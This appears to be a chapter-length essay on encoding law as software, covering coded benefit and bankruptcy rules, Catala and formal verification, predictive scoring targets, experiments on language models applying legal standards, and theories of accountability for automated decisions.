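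The law is definite on how to treat several types of debt together, because courts agree that each debt should be considered separately. Someone who owes both child support and a student loan therefore needs an answer about each. Escher and colleagues tested all 15 tools on invented debtors with different combinations of debts. Only two tools gave correct and complete advice, one from a team of computer scientists and one from a mixed team.

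Most of the computer scientists thought the task was simple and relied on the wording of the excerpt. Several teams concluded that a person could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but decided that was what the text meant. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so she never learned that she might get relief from her student loan.

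The law students generally understood the statute, but much of what they understood was left out of the code. The outlines or flowcharts they made for their partners often didn't specify what should happen when someone had more than one kind of debt. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool was jumping to the wrong question. His partner said any problem must be in the outline, and they left the tool unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

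The two successful teams talked more. One was a pair of computer scientists, one of whom doubted the other's reading of the statute and checked the statute. The other was a mixed team, in which the law student read court decisions aloud, asked his partner what each file of the program did, and eventually wrote his instructions in a form close to code.

One success among six teams and one among nine are too few to measure how much a lawyer helps. The more than 100 hours of recordings that Escher and colleagues collected are better evidence, because they show where a correct understanding turned into a wrong instruction. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar job in one sitting, which is closer to a small charity's project than to commercial tax software, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long timelines. A lawyer also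 does not help much if managers want something other than what the lawyer advises, as with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that charged welfare recipients with debts they did not owe.

"Undue hardship" is a standard, and American courts differ in how they apply it. Most use the Brunner test, under which a debtor must prove that she could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Other courts weigh all of the debtor's circumstances.

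| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that no student loan qualified for relief | 1 | 0 |
| Left the user to decide what it meant | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced it with a strict test | 0 | 5 |
| Told the user to ask a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

None of the teams without a law student recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. The law students all did, and five of the six interpreted it more strictly than the courts do. Many of them replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the student loans of people above that line. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, whereas judges allow debtors a few comforts, such as a television or a pet.

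The law students explained that software needs clear boundaries, which justifies choosing a number but not a harsh one. A line at twice the poverty level would have been just as easy to code and would have let far more people qualify. In Kaplow's terms, these teams turned a standard into a rule, but they did it in a single afternoon, without the study and debate that normally make rules hard to create.

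Escher and colleagues also asked the participants whether court clerks without legal training could use their tools to decide real cases. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 said yes, though they were the participants least able to see what their tools had got wrong. All six law students said no, as did the two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners.

The teams did this work in 2021. A programmer today can ask a language model about the statute and, if the model is good, learn about the Brunner test and the need to assess each debt separately. This should prevent many of the errors that came from ignorance. The programmer would still have to decide how much hardship is enough, because the courts have not set a threshold.

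### Rules that nobody adopted

Citron's central argument is that if programmers make policy when they fill gaps, they do so without the usual procedures for making it. American administrative law treats a decision about one person differently from a rule for many. Someone about to lose her benefits can demand a hearing, as the plaintiffs in *Goldberg v. Kelly* did. An agency making a rule for thousands of people cannot practically hear each of them, so instead it usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect.

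Software can mix decisions about one person with rules for everyone. Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the software classifies her as not homeless. An official may have recorded her stay with her sister wrongly, and then she needs a hearing about the facts. Or a programmer may have coded a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The state would then have made a new policy that she and everyone else should have had a chance to comment on. She cannot tell which happened, so she does not know which protection to ask for.

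Citron found from Colorado's own notes on software corrections that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women, contrary to federal law, and another cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems. One was too generous, giving food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

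The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in that period. Newspapers reported the error about cancer patients, but the state took about two years to correct it. Meanwhile, staff who knew what the law required had to enter false information to make the software produce the right result, and officials issued nearly 6,000 pages of instructions for working around its faults. State employees had coded the rules and a contractor built the software that ran them, so the errors cannot be blamed on an outside company that did not know the state's policies.

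The figure of 900 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the system's rules were wrong, and it includes only the errors that somebody found and corrected. Citron calls Colorado a worst case, but adds, rightly, that less dramatic errors elsewhere are more likely to stay hidden.

Citron argues that a programming mistake can be a new rule even if the agency never intended to change its policy, because courts look at what an agency does. In one case, a federal appeals court found that an agency had adopted a new rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. Software applies its code in every case, so by this test the code is a rule. An agency could also argue that its programmers only interpreted existing rules, which usually does not require public comment. Citron concedes that this exemption might cover some coded rules, and that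 it is difficult to tell which when outsiders cannot read the code.

Her argument works better for some of these rules than for others. Federal law had already settled whether women with breast cancer could be refused Medicaid, so public consultation could not have made the code lawful. Someone needed to compare the code with the statute and correct it. Public comment is useful where the law leaves a choice open, as with the meaning of "a month" in the heating allowance. Comparing the code with the text will not produce the answer there, and a search for bugs will miss the choice because the programmer has not made a mistake.

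### Writing the law and the code together

One response is to make the choices earlier. In an approach called rules as code, people who draft legislation work with programmers from the start, and the government produces both a version of the rule for people and one that computers can run. A programmer on the heating allowance would ask whether a month means a calendar month or four weeks while the council could still write the answer into the scheme. Councillors and residents could discuss the question with the rest of the scheme. This meets Citron's objection, at least for new rules and for the questions that somebody thinks to ask.

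Involving programmers in drafting a rule gives them more influence over policy. Citron reports that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A hardship clause may disappear this way before anyone has voted on it. Dropping the clause can be sensible, but the reason should be that it does too little good, not that it is difficult to code.

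*When logic lays down the law* considers going further and making the algorithm, or the program itself, the official law. The law and the code could then not differ, but nobody would be able to show that the code was wrong. People could say that Colorado's software broke the law because a separate statute gave cancer patients coverage. If the software had been the law, the unauthorised income limits would have been valid until the legislature repealed them.

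A less drastic solution is to keep the two texts separate but make them easy to compare. In an ordinary program, a programmer may combine a general rule and its exceptions into one long set of conditions, so a lawyer can't easily find the part that corresponds to a particular clause. In *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), Grimmelmann describes a different goal for coding tax law, a program that follows the tax code clause by clause and gets the same results.

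Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed a programming language for this purpose and described it in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law*. In Catala, programmers place each piece of code next to the passage of law it translates. The code follows the usual structure of statutes, with a general rule followed by exceptions that override it. For the heating allowance, one block of code would refuse households with incomes of £1,500 or more, and another, marked as an exception, would pay those in hardship. If the council later changed the hardship clause, the programmer would change only the second block. If two exceptions with no order of priority gave different results for the same household, the program would report a conflict. An ordinary program would generally apply whichever exception the programmer had put first, without showing that the law had left the question open.

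Catala's designers tried it on French family benefits and found an error in the government's official software. This is good evidence that close comparison exposes mistakes, but one success does not show how many it would miss. Catala cannot define hardship, but it can show exactly where the definition belongs, which makes it harder for someone to invent one unnoticed.

France's income tax software shows how hard it becomes to compare software with the law when the code is old. The tax authority wrote its calculation in a special language that dates from 1990, and later added workarounds in another language to keep up with changes in the law. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, built a replacement for the system that translates this code into a working program. They had to reconstruct the exact meaning of the old language, partly by studying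 how the existing system behaved, and they checked their results against the tax authority's private tests. The authority then began moving to the new system. Matching the old results was necessary to avoid changing people's tax bills by accident, but it shows only that the new software calculates what the old software did. If the old code contained a misreading of tax law that the tests did not catch, a faithful rewrite would preserve it.

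### What a machine-checked proof can establish

Formal verification covers all the cases that a program will meet, within stated limits, while testing can cover only some of them. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it. Another program checks each step of the proof. For the heating allowance, the specification might require the program to approve a household exactly when its recorded monthly income is below £1,500. A valid proof would rule out a mistake at £1,499.99 or any other figure, including ones no tester would think to try.

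Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost any benefits agency. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years of expert work. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Cost is therefore now a much weaker reason to leave important software unproved.

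A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the law. If the specification defines a month as four weeks and the council meant a calendar month, the proof will be valid and the program will still pay the wrong households. The properties in Anthropic's project are easier to specify than a legal rule because programmers broadly agree on what counts as a crash or a memory error, while people often dispute what a statute means.

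Proofs can still be useful for law. The error that ruined 13 of the 15 bankruptcy tools was structural, and a simple specification would have caught it by requiring advice on each type of debt present, for every combination of the three types. Only seven combinations include at least one debt, so the teams could have checked them by hand. But to write that specification, someone had to know that the debts were separate. A team that believed a student loan could wipe out a debt from fraud would have written that belief into the specification and then correctly proved that its tool followed it.

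Tests of final answers can miss two errors that cancel out. Xiao and Cai examined nine public benchmarks, which are sets of problems for measuring how well AI systems apply written policies, and found an example in DeonticBench. This benchmark gives a language model a statute and the facts of a case. The model either answers directly or translates the problem into a program in the logic language Prolog, and the program then produces the answer. The benchmark also includes reference programs that are supposed to show the correct reasoning.

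In one tax case, Alice supports her father, Bob. The law allows an exemption of $2,000 each for the taxpayer and every dependant, so Alice should get $4,000. The reference program left out Alice's own exemption and counted Bob twice. The total was still $4,000, so the tax came out right and the answer passed the benchmark's scoring. When Xiao and Cai removed the duplicate, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax changed. If an agency reused that program's rules for a taxpayer with no dependants, that person would get no exemption.

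Checking the exemptions separately, or testing a second case in which Alice supported nobody, would have exposed both errors at once. An agency that tests its software mainly on typical cases and checks only the final payment can miss this kind of fault for years, because errors that cancel out in those cases leave the payment correct.

Faulty tests can also make good translations look bad. In another benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it treated an answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and marked it wrong. After Xiao and Cai corrected this, the share of answers accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three language models, although the answers had not changed. The low scores therefore reflected the scoring program rather than the models' ability to apply tax law. Xiao and Cai chose which benchmarks to examine and checked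 some parts more thoroughly than others, so their findings do not show how common such errors are.

Language models have also made it easier to find the choices that a rule leaves open. Before adopting software, an agency could repeat the speed-limit experiment by asking several models to code the same rule separately and running all the versions on the same past cases. If the versions gave different results for the household that earns £350 a week, the agency would know that it had to define a month, and could refer the question to someone with the authority to make rules. Matching results would be less informative, because models trained on similar material may misread the rule in the same way.

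## Rules learned from data and rules applied by language models

A programmer who codes the hardship clause of the heating allowance has to invent a definition of hardship. If the city used predictive optimization instead, it would get a rule that no councillor, official or programmer wrote.

Predictive optimization, in which software derives the rule from data, takes four steps. The city chooses an outcome to predict, called the target, such as a household losing its electricity supply. Software uses past cases to fit a score that estimates each new household's probability of that outcome. The city then sets a threshold and pays each household whose score reaches it. Statistical methods can fit the score, but people have to choose the target and the threshold.

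### Choosing the target and the threshold

Suppose the city has records of 400 households with incomes just over £1,500 a month, and knows what happened to them over the following year.

| Type of household (100 of each) | Lost their electricity supply | Had someone in hospital that winter |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults sharing a flat | 30 | 2 |
| Families with small children | 20 | 5 |
| Pensioners living alone | 4 | 16 |
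| Households with medical equipment at home | 1 | 12 |

The simplest score for a household is the share of past households of its type that had the outcome. If the city predicts disconnection with a threshold of 10%, it pays the young adults and the families. If it predicts hospital admission with the same threshold, it pays the pensioners and the households with medical equipment. The two rules have no recipients in common, although both come from the same records and neither contains a statistical mistake. A household with a dialysis machine may pay the electricity bill before it buys food, so it ranks last when the score predicts disconnection.

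The threshold is also a policy choice, because it sets the most the city will spend to prevent one disconnection, and more data would not help the city choose that amount. Suppose the allowance costs £200 per household each winter and always prevents a disconnection that would otherwise happen. Paying 100 families costs £20,000 and prevents 20 disconnections, at £1,000 each. Paying 100 pensioners costs the same but prevents only four, at £5,000 each. If the city is willing to spend up to *v* pounds to prevent one disconnection, it should pay households whose risk is at least 200/*v*. A threshold of 20% therefore means spending up to £1,000 to prevent a disconnection, and a threshold of 4% means spending up to £5,000.

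The calculation also assumed that the payment always works. A score estimates the risk of disconnection, but the city also needs to know how much its help would reduce that risk. If the young adults owed far more than £200, the allowance might save only three of the 30 from disconnection. If it saved ten of the 20 families, the money would be better spent on the families, despite their lower risk. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the same problem for policing. An accurate forecast of where crimes will happen may only lead to more arrests there, and the police would have to run an experiment to find out whether patrols deter crime.

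When money is short, an agency serves people in order of their scores until the budget runs out, and that point becomes the threshold. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) argues that prioritizing people when resources are very scarce inevitably leaves some groups worse off, and that the size of the gap depends on how the priorities are structured. The paper connects this to earlier fieldwork on homelessness in North America, where services that meant to protect women and children left single men at the bottom of every list.

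### Health costs and housing priorities

A study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss, shows how an algorithm's target can hide a choice made by its developers. A healthcare system used an algorithm to select patients for a programme of extra care. The developers chose healthcare costs as the target, apparently because they expected costs to reflect need. But Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races, because of racial disparities in who seeks care and who receives it. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have solved this.

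Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that the healthcare system may have wanted to reduce its costs, regardless of who benefited. If so, the target matched the goal, and people should have objected to the goal. The usual conclusion, that the developers should have picked a better measure of health, would then call for a change of policy, even if everyone involved described it as a technical correction.

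Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's research on housing assistance, described in the same chapter, supports the opposite conclusion. They compared having officials write priorities through discussion with learning priorities from data. Housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities may have wanted to reward military service, but officials rarely gave reasons for such priorities, and their reasons are hard to reconstruct afterwards. To train a model, officials would have had to agree on a target, and somebody would have had to defend the preference for veterans openly.

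People can deliberate over a rule without stating their values, and a learned rule need not conceal them. It matters more whether those in charge publish the rule's target and have to justify it. Anyone who knows that a score predicts costs can ask whether costs track illness, but a patient who is told only that she is "low risk" cannot. Johnson and Zhang's finding does not show that a learned ranking would have been fairer. An authority that wanted to help both veterans and overstretched tenants would have to combine the two aims in one target and still decide how much each should count.

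### When nobody debates the criteria

People can argue about each criterion and its weight in a written scheme, but under predictive optimization they argue mainly about the target, and fitting the model to data determines the weights. This makes it harder to pursue several aims at once. A university that selects students by debate can consider academic promise, leadership, unusual experience and financial need. If it uses a model, it has to combine all of these in the target, usually as a weighted sum. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that such composite targets quickly become unwieldy and that people seldom debate them properly.

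Some criteria also remain in use only because nobody has to propose them. If households that apply after midnight lose their electricity more often, a model may favour late applications. A councillor who suggested this would have to explain why it was fair, but the only justification for a learned criterion is that it predicted the outcome in the past. Under a learned rule, an insurer may charge the owner of a red sports car more because such cars have more accidents, even if she is an excellent driver. Written rules such as the £1,500 limit group people just as crudely, but she could at least ask whoever chose the groups to defend them.

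*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that researchers tend to treat a prediction of risk as if it settled who should receive housing, without asking what counts as harm, which risks should come first and which services should address them. They also tend to ignore people's strengths, such as ties to relatives, although other research shows that these ties affect the risk of homelessness.

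### Giving the standard to a language model

A language model does not need a target or a threshold. The city can give it the hardship clause and an applicant's letter and ask for a decision. Turing's clerk could not apply that clause because he had no procedure to replace judgment, but the model's training provides one. Again, nobody fully wrote the rule, because the city wrote only "undue hardship" and the model supplies nearly all of what the phrase means in practice.

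It is hard to test whether a model does this well, because people often disagree about the right answer. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, made this objection to earlier experiments and argued that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, partly avoided this problem. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and invented a dispute that the hidden term would settle. In one dispute, a musician cancelled a concert after a fall, and readers had to decide whether his agency was still owed its commission. The questions had four possible answers, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and the language models 88% of the time.

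The models' predictions depended on the contracts themselves, not only on what contracts usually say. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms of the contracts, the predictions shifted to match, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. Where the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time, though this was still better than any group of people. The models also consistently failed in one scenario, in which a drinks company refused to buy surplus bottles.

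Another experiment by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran concerned which state's law should govern a claim by a passenger injured in a friend's car. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law in every version of the case, whereas 61 US federal judges did so only 52% of the time. Some versions gave a rule for choosing the state, and others gave a standard. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, which is harsh where the law is a standard, since a judge may have been using the discretion it allows. But the judges also made mistakes under the rule, and their results under the rule and the standard did not differ significantly.

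These results overturn the claim that a machine can use only facts that somebody has listed or quantified in advance, and the broader claim that it cannot apply a standard. Most of the bad results come from older models. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) found that GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with a federal appeals court about whether a legal text was ambiguous in four of only eight cases tested. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board and averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners' warning that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" is still useful, because an agency that only skims a model's decisions will miss this kind of failure.

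The successes also came from questions that the law or the parties had already settled. Arbel and Hoffman say that their method reveals little about gaps that require a decision about values, and the hardship clause has such gaps. The Thai bar exam experiment in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) suggests how language models may handle them. Three human examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers. The examiners and the models agreed well where the regulations specified how to grade. Where the regulations did not, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading.

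If a model settled every borderline hardship claim the same way, its decisions would look consistent, and the city might never learn that another answer was also defensible. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this risk for disputed legal terms in general, such as "vehicle" in a park's ban on vehicles, which may or may not cover an ambulance. Asking a model for the answer assumes that there is only one correct answer. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) add in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape the models, so the meaning a court or council receives may partly reflect a company's choices.

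### Asking the same question twice

In early experiments, models often contradicted themselves. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme prepared 500 questions from real cases and asked leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, which party should win. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even on the setting meant to make them as predictable as possible.

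In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked in nine different wordings whether the policy covered the loss. One version asked "yes or no", another "no or yes", and another whether the model disagreed that the loss was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer all nine times. GPT-4, the best-known model, was more consistent than this suggests, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some wordings were also confusing enough that people could misread them.

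A separate problem was that GPT-4 sometimes disagreed with most people about what an insurance policy covered. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered sudden flows of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought that it covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. Even after Purushothama and colleagues adjusted for the way GPT-4 used its probability scale, its answers matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always answered "covered".

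Newer models have improved more on consistency than on agreement. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up study by Petersen and others in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still matched human judgments poorly. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks in *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 models that judged texts other than legal cases, though the loss was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

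People are inconsistent too, as the decisions of Harris County's magistrates showed. The city could fix the wording of its question to the model, which would remove one source of variation. But someone would have to choose that wording, and if another version produced more refusals, the choice would affect households much as the choice of a threshold does. Pruss and Allen similarly argue that judges who consult models to make their rulings more objective still have to make discretionary decisions to find the ordinary meaning of a text. The city also cannot control how applicants write, so it should test whether a fluent letter and a clumsy one with the same facts get the same result.

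Ranking people is a harder test for language models than answering yes or no. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had two small language models compare pairs of households using records of people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. They combined each model's answers into a ranking from most to least vulnerable, then repeated the process and measured how well the model's two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The results ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, depending on the model and the group of households, so a family's place in the queue would depend heavily on which run an agency used.

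Both models were far weaker than the best language models of the time, so the result is little guide to what those could do. Pokharel and colleagues used them because confidential records could not leave their own computers. A welfare agency may face the same restriction, and should test the model it can use.

The study also shows how hard it is to use officials' decisions as the standard for correct answers. The official vulnerability scores predicted moderately well which single adults received intensive help, but they did little better than chance for families and young people. The availability of suitable housing also affected who got help. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), child welfare caseworkers resolve unclear cases in meetings with colleagues and supervisors, and a language model on its own does not reproduce that process.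 The practitioners who co-wrote the paper still saw value in using models to find important information in case files.

### Sympathetic applicants

Sympathy affects judges more than it legally should. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges, in versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompting the model to decide more like the judges did not work.

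Other experiments show that such things can affect language models' decisions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial criminal cases, varying the defendant's background and courtroom statement but not the basic case. Across 432,000 decisions, emotional appeals sometimes backfired, possibly because the simulated jurors took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The political views assigned to a juror also strongly affected how severe the verdict was. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including versions of ChatGPT 5. They showed a weaker halo effect than people do, meaning that one good quality had less influence on how they judged a person's other qualities. But they were more likely than people to judge victims morally better because they were victims.

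A model's response to sympathy therefore depends on the model, its task and its assigned role. A model that ignored sympathy when deciding on the heating allowance would still have to consider the dialysis machine, because illness and cost are relevant to hardship even on a strict reading of the clause. A moving letter should count no more than a plain one that describes the same facts. A model that behaved as GPT-4o did in the war crimes case might therefore serve a shy applicant better than an official would.

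### Judging well and answering for it

Who should answer for a refusal is a separate question. In a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner said of evenly balanced cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A person's coin toss is no more accurate than a machine's, so this preference makes sense only because we can confront the person about it, and because human judges belong to a system of courts that review one another and face political pressure. These reasons would still hold if models improved, and they don't count against the models' accuracy. A city could reasonably use a model's judgment while making a named official answer for the result.

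In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges even if they can predict exactly what a good human judge would decide. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the predictions would come from correlations among things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. "Patterns of syntax" seems too shallow a description of Arbel and Hoffman's results, since their models responded to changes in what a contract provided. But the objection raises a practical problem, because a household could receive a refusal with three paragraphs of reasons that did not produce the decision.

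### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Posner doubts that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are reliably the real ones. Models learn from published opinions, which he calls the "official story" of law, and can write a convincing opinion whatever led to the result. He does not think that judges' opinions are fully candid either. The war crimes experiment gives grounds for that suspicion, because a judge who was swayed by a likeable defendant is unlikely to say so in her opinion.

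The consistency experiments provide indirect evidence that models' explanations can be incomplete. If a model's answer favours one party on the first run and the other on the second, with identical facts, those facts cannot explain the change. If asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" changes the answer, an explanation that discusses only the insurance policy omits something that affected the decision. This evidence is strongest for older models. More stable answers would not prove that the explanations were complete, because a model could refuse the same household every time for a reason missing from its explanations.

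Arbel and Hoffman's work shows how an explanation might be incomplete even when the answer is right. They estimated that about two-thirds of their models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and about a third from the specific language of the contract. An explanation that cited only the contract's clauses would therefore omit most of the basis for the prediction and could mislead. In a benefits case, relying on general expectations about similar households could also be unlawful, because *Goldberg v. Kelly* required the decision-maker to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

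The city can test a model's reasons by running the same case again with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an official. If the reason given in the letter is that the household had only two months of unpaid bills, the city can change this to four and see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the unpaid bills did not decide the case on their own. The city can also change facts that the letter does not mention, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood. If one of those changes reverses the decision, the stated reasons were incomplete, though the city will find this out only for the facts it thinks to change.

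## What accountability requires and how automation alters it

A language model can send a household written reasons for refusing a heating allowance, but the household may still have nobody to argue with. People who object to this usually say that the decision lacks accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens compares that word to a dustbin filled with good intentions. He defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

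In the city, the actor might be the head of the benefits office and the forum a committee of councillors. She must appear before the committee and explain why refusals doubled in January. The councillors can question her figures, conclude that she handled the change badly, and press the council to replace her. This would not be accountability if she were free to stay away or if the councillors had to listen in silence.

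Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them but requires only that they be possible, and they can be informal or come from someone other than the body hearing the account. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone but can publish a finding that leads parliament to put pressure on a minister.

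### Transparency, control, responsibility and liability

If the city publishes its program's code on a website, it has provided transparency. Bovens regards transparency as necessary for accountability but insufficient, because no particular forum has to examine the code and nobody has to answer questions about it.

If the council tells the benefits office before winter that "a month" means a calendar month, it is exercising control. Accountability is one form of control, but it comes afterwards, when the office has to explain what it did. The two affect each other. For example, an office that expects questions in March will be more careful in November.

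A person can be responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, without having to answer to a forum. A programmer who realises that her definition of a month will exclude eligible households, and says nothing, is to blame even if nobody finds out. Conversely, a minister who could not have prevented a clerk's mistake may still have to account for it to parliament.

Liability is a duty to compensate. Suppose the law makes the city pay for any harm its software causes, and the software wrongly refuses a household, whose pipes then freeze. The city can pay for the repairs without explaining anything.

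### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as institutions handed work to computers, people would more often suffer harm for which nobody was held accountable. She identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) applied the list to software that learns from data.

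"Many hands" means that so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is to blame. A councillor chose the £1,500 limit, a supplier's programmer defined a month, and a clerk counted a lodger's rent as income. Machine learning adds the people who chose the target, collected the records and chose between versions of the model. It may also add another company, whose ready-made model the supplier adapted for a purpose its makers never considered. Cooper and colleagues think investigators can trace such harms, though with difficulty.

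The problem is older than software, and Bovens describes four ways for a forum to handle it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top answerable, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own actions. Judging individuals is the fairest but requires the most investigation. Treating the organisation as one actor works best for a household that has been refused, because the household can complain to the city without finding the programmer.

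Whether a software fault is unavoidable depends on the tools available, although the word "bug" makes faults sound like natural hazards. As machine-checked proofs become easier to produce, the errors they rule out become harder to excuse. Learned rules give developers a newer way to present errors as unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers could describe each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, although somebody decided that 6% was low enough to release the system.

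Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet causes the death but intends nothing. Such blame can hide human decisions, as a case in Brookings Institution's *Why AI is just automation* shows. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital system used a points formula to ration its first Covid vaccines. The formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of catching the disease, so it favoured older staff, some of whom worked from home. Only five of 1,300 residents (doctors in training, many of whom treated patients in person) got a place in the first round. When people complained, a review added two more. The formula did what its designers had specified, and people kept it after seeing the result.

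Ownership without liability is the practice of claiming strong rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for the harm it does. Companies cite trade secrecy to refuse inspection, and they put the disclaimers in terms that users accept with a click. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of such harms, under which the company best placed to prevent the harm pays even if nobody proves it was at fault. This would help victims and give companies a reason to be careful. It would do less for accountability, because a company that can settle every claim by paying may never have to explain what went wrong.

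They also give a reason for optimism. Researchers came to expect developers to look for discrimination by software and correct it, when developers could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent property of statistics. This changed what counts as an excuse, though a profession's expectations have little effect on a company that ignores them.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers obscure the people who could be held accountable. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines, no such person exists. His argument has five premises.

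1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine's operator has that control while the machine works as the manual specifies. If it departs from the specification, responsibility passes to the manufacturer.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither operator nor manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
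4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or serves places without experts.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It follows that learning machines will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait.

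The argument does not cover coded rules. Matthias says that errors in a conventional program are always the programmer's and someone can always identify and fix them. The argument also does not fully cover a score that the city fits once and then leaves alone. People may not be able to tell from such a model why a household was refused, but the city can test it on thousands of households before using it, and it will not change afterwards.

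Even for the lift, the first premise supports less than Matthias needs. The manufacturer could not foresee this wait but knew that some waits would be bad. Matthias replies that a statistical fact does not guarantee against errors, so it does not settle who is responsible. That reply is fair if the question is who deserves blame for this particular wait. But somebody also chose to install a lift that occasionally strands people, and had full control over that choice. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, which allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

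The same reply applies to a city that adopts a program knowing it will wrongly refuse about 5% of eligible households. The head of the benefits office cannot predict which households these will be, but she can tell the committee why she accepted 5%, what the alternatives were and how a refused household can appeal. Bovens's definition requires no more foresight than that. She also had a choice that Matthias's fifth premise rules out, because a city, unlike the operator of a Mars rover, can go back to using officials.

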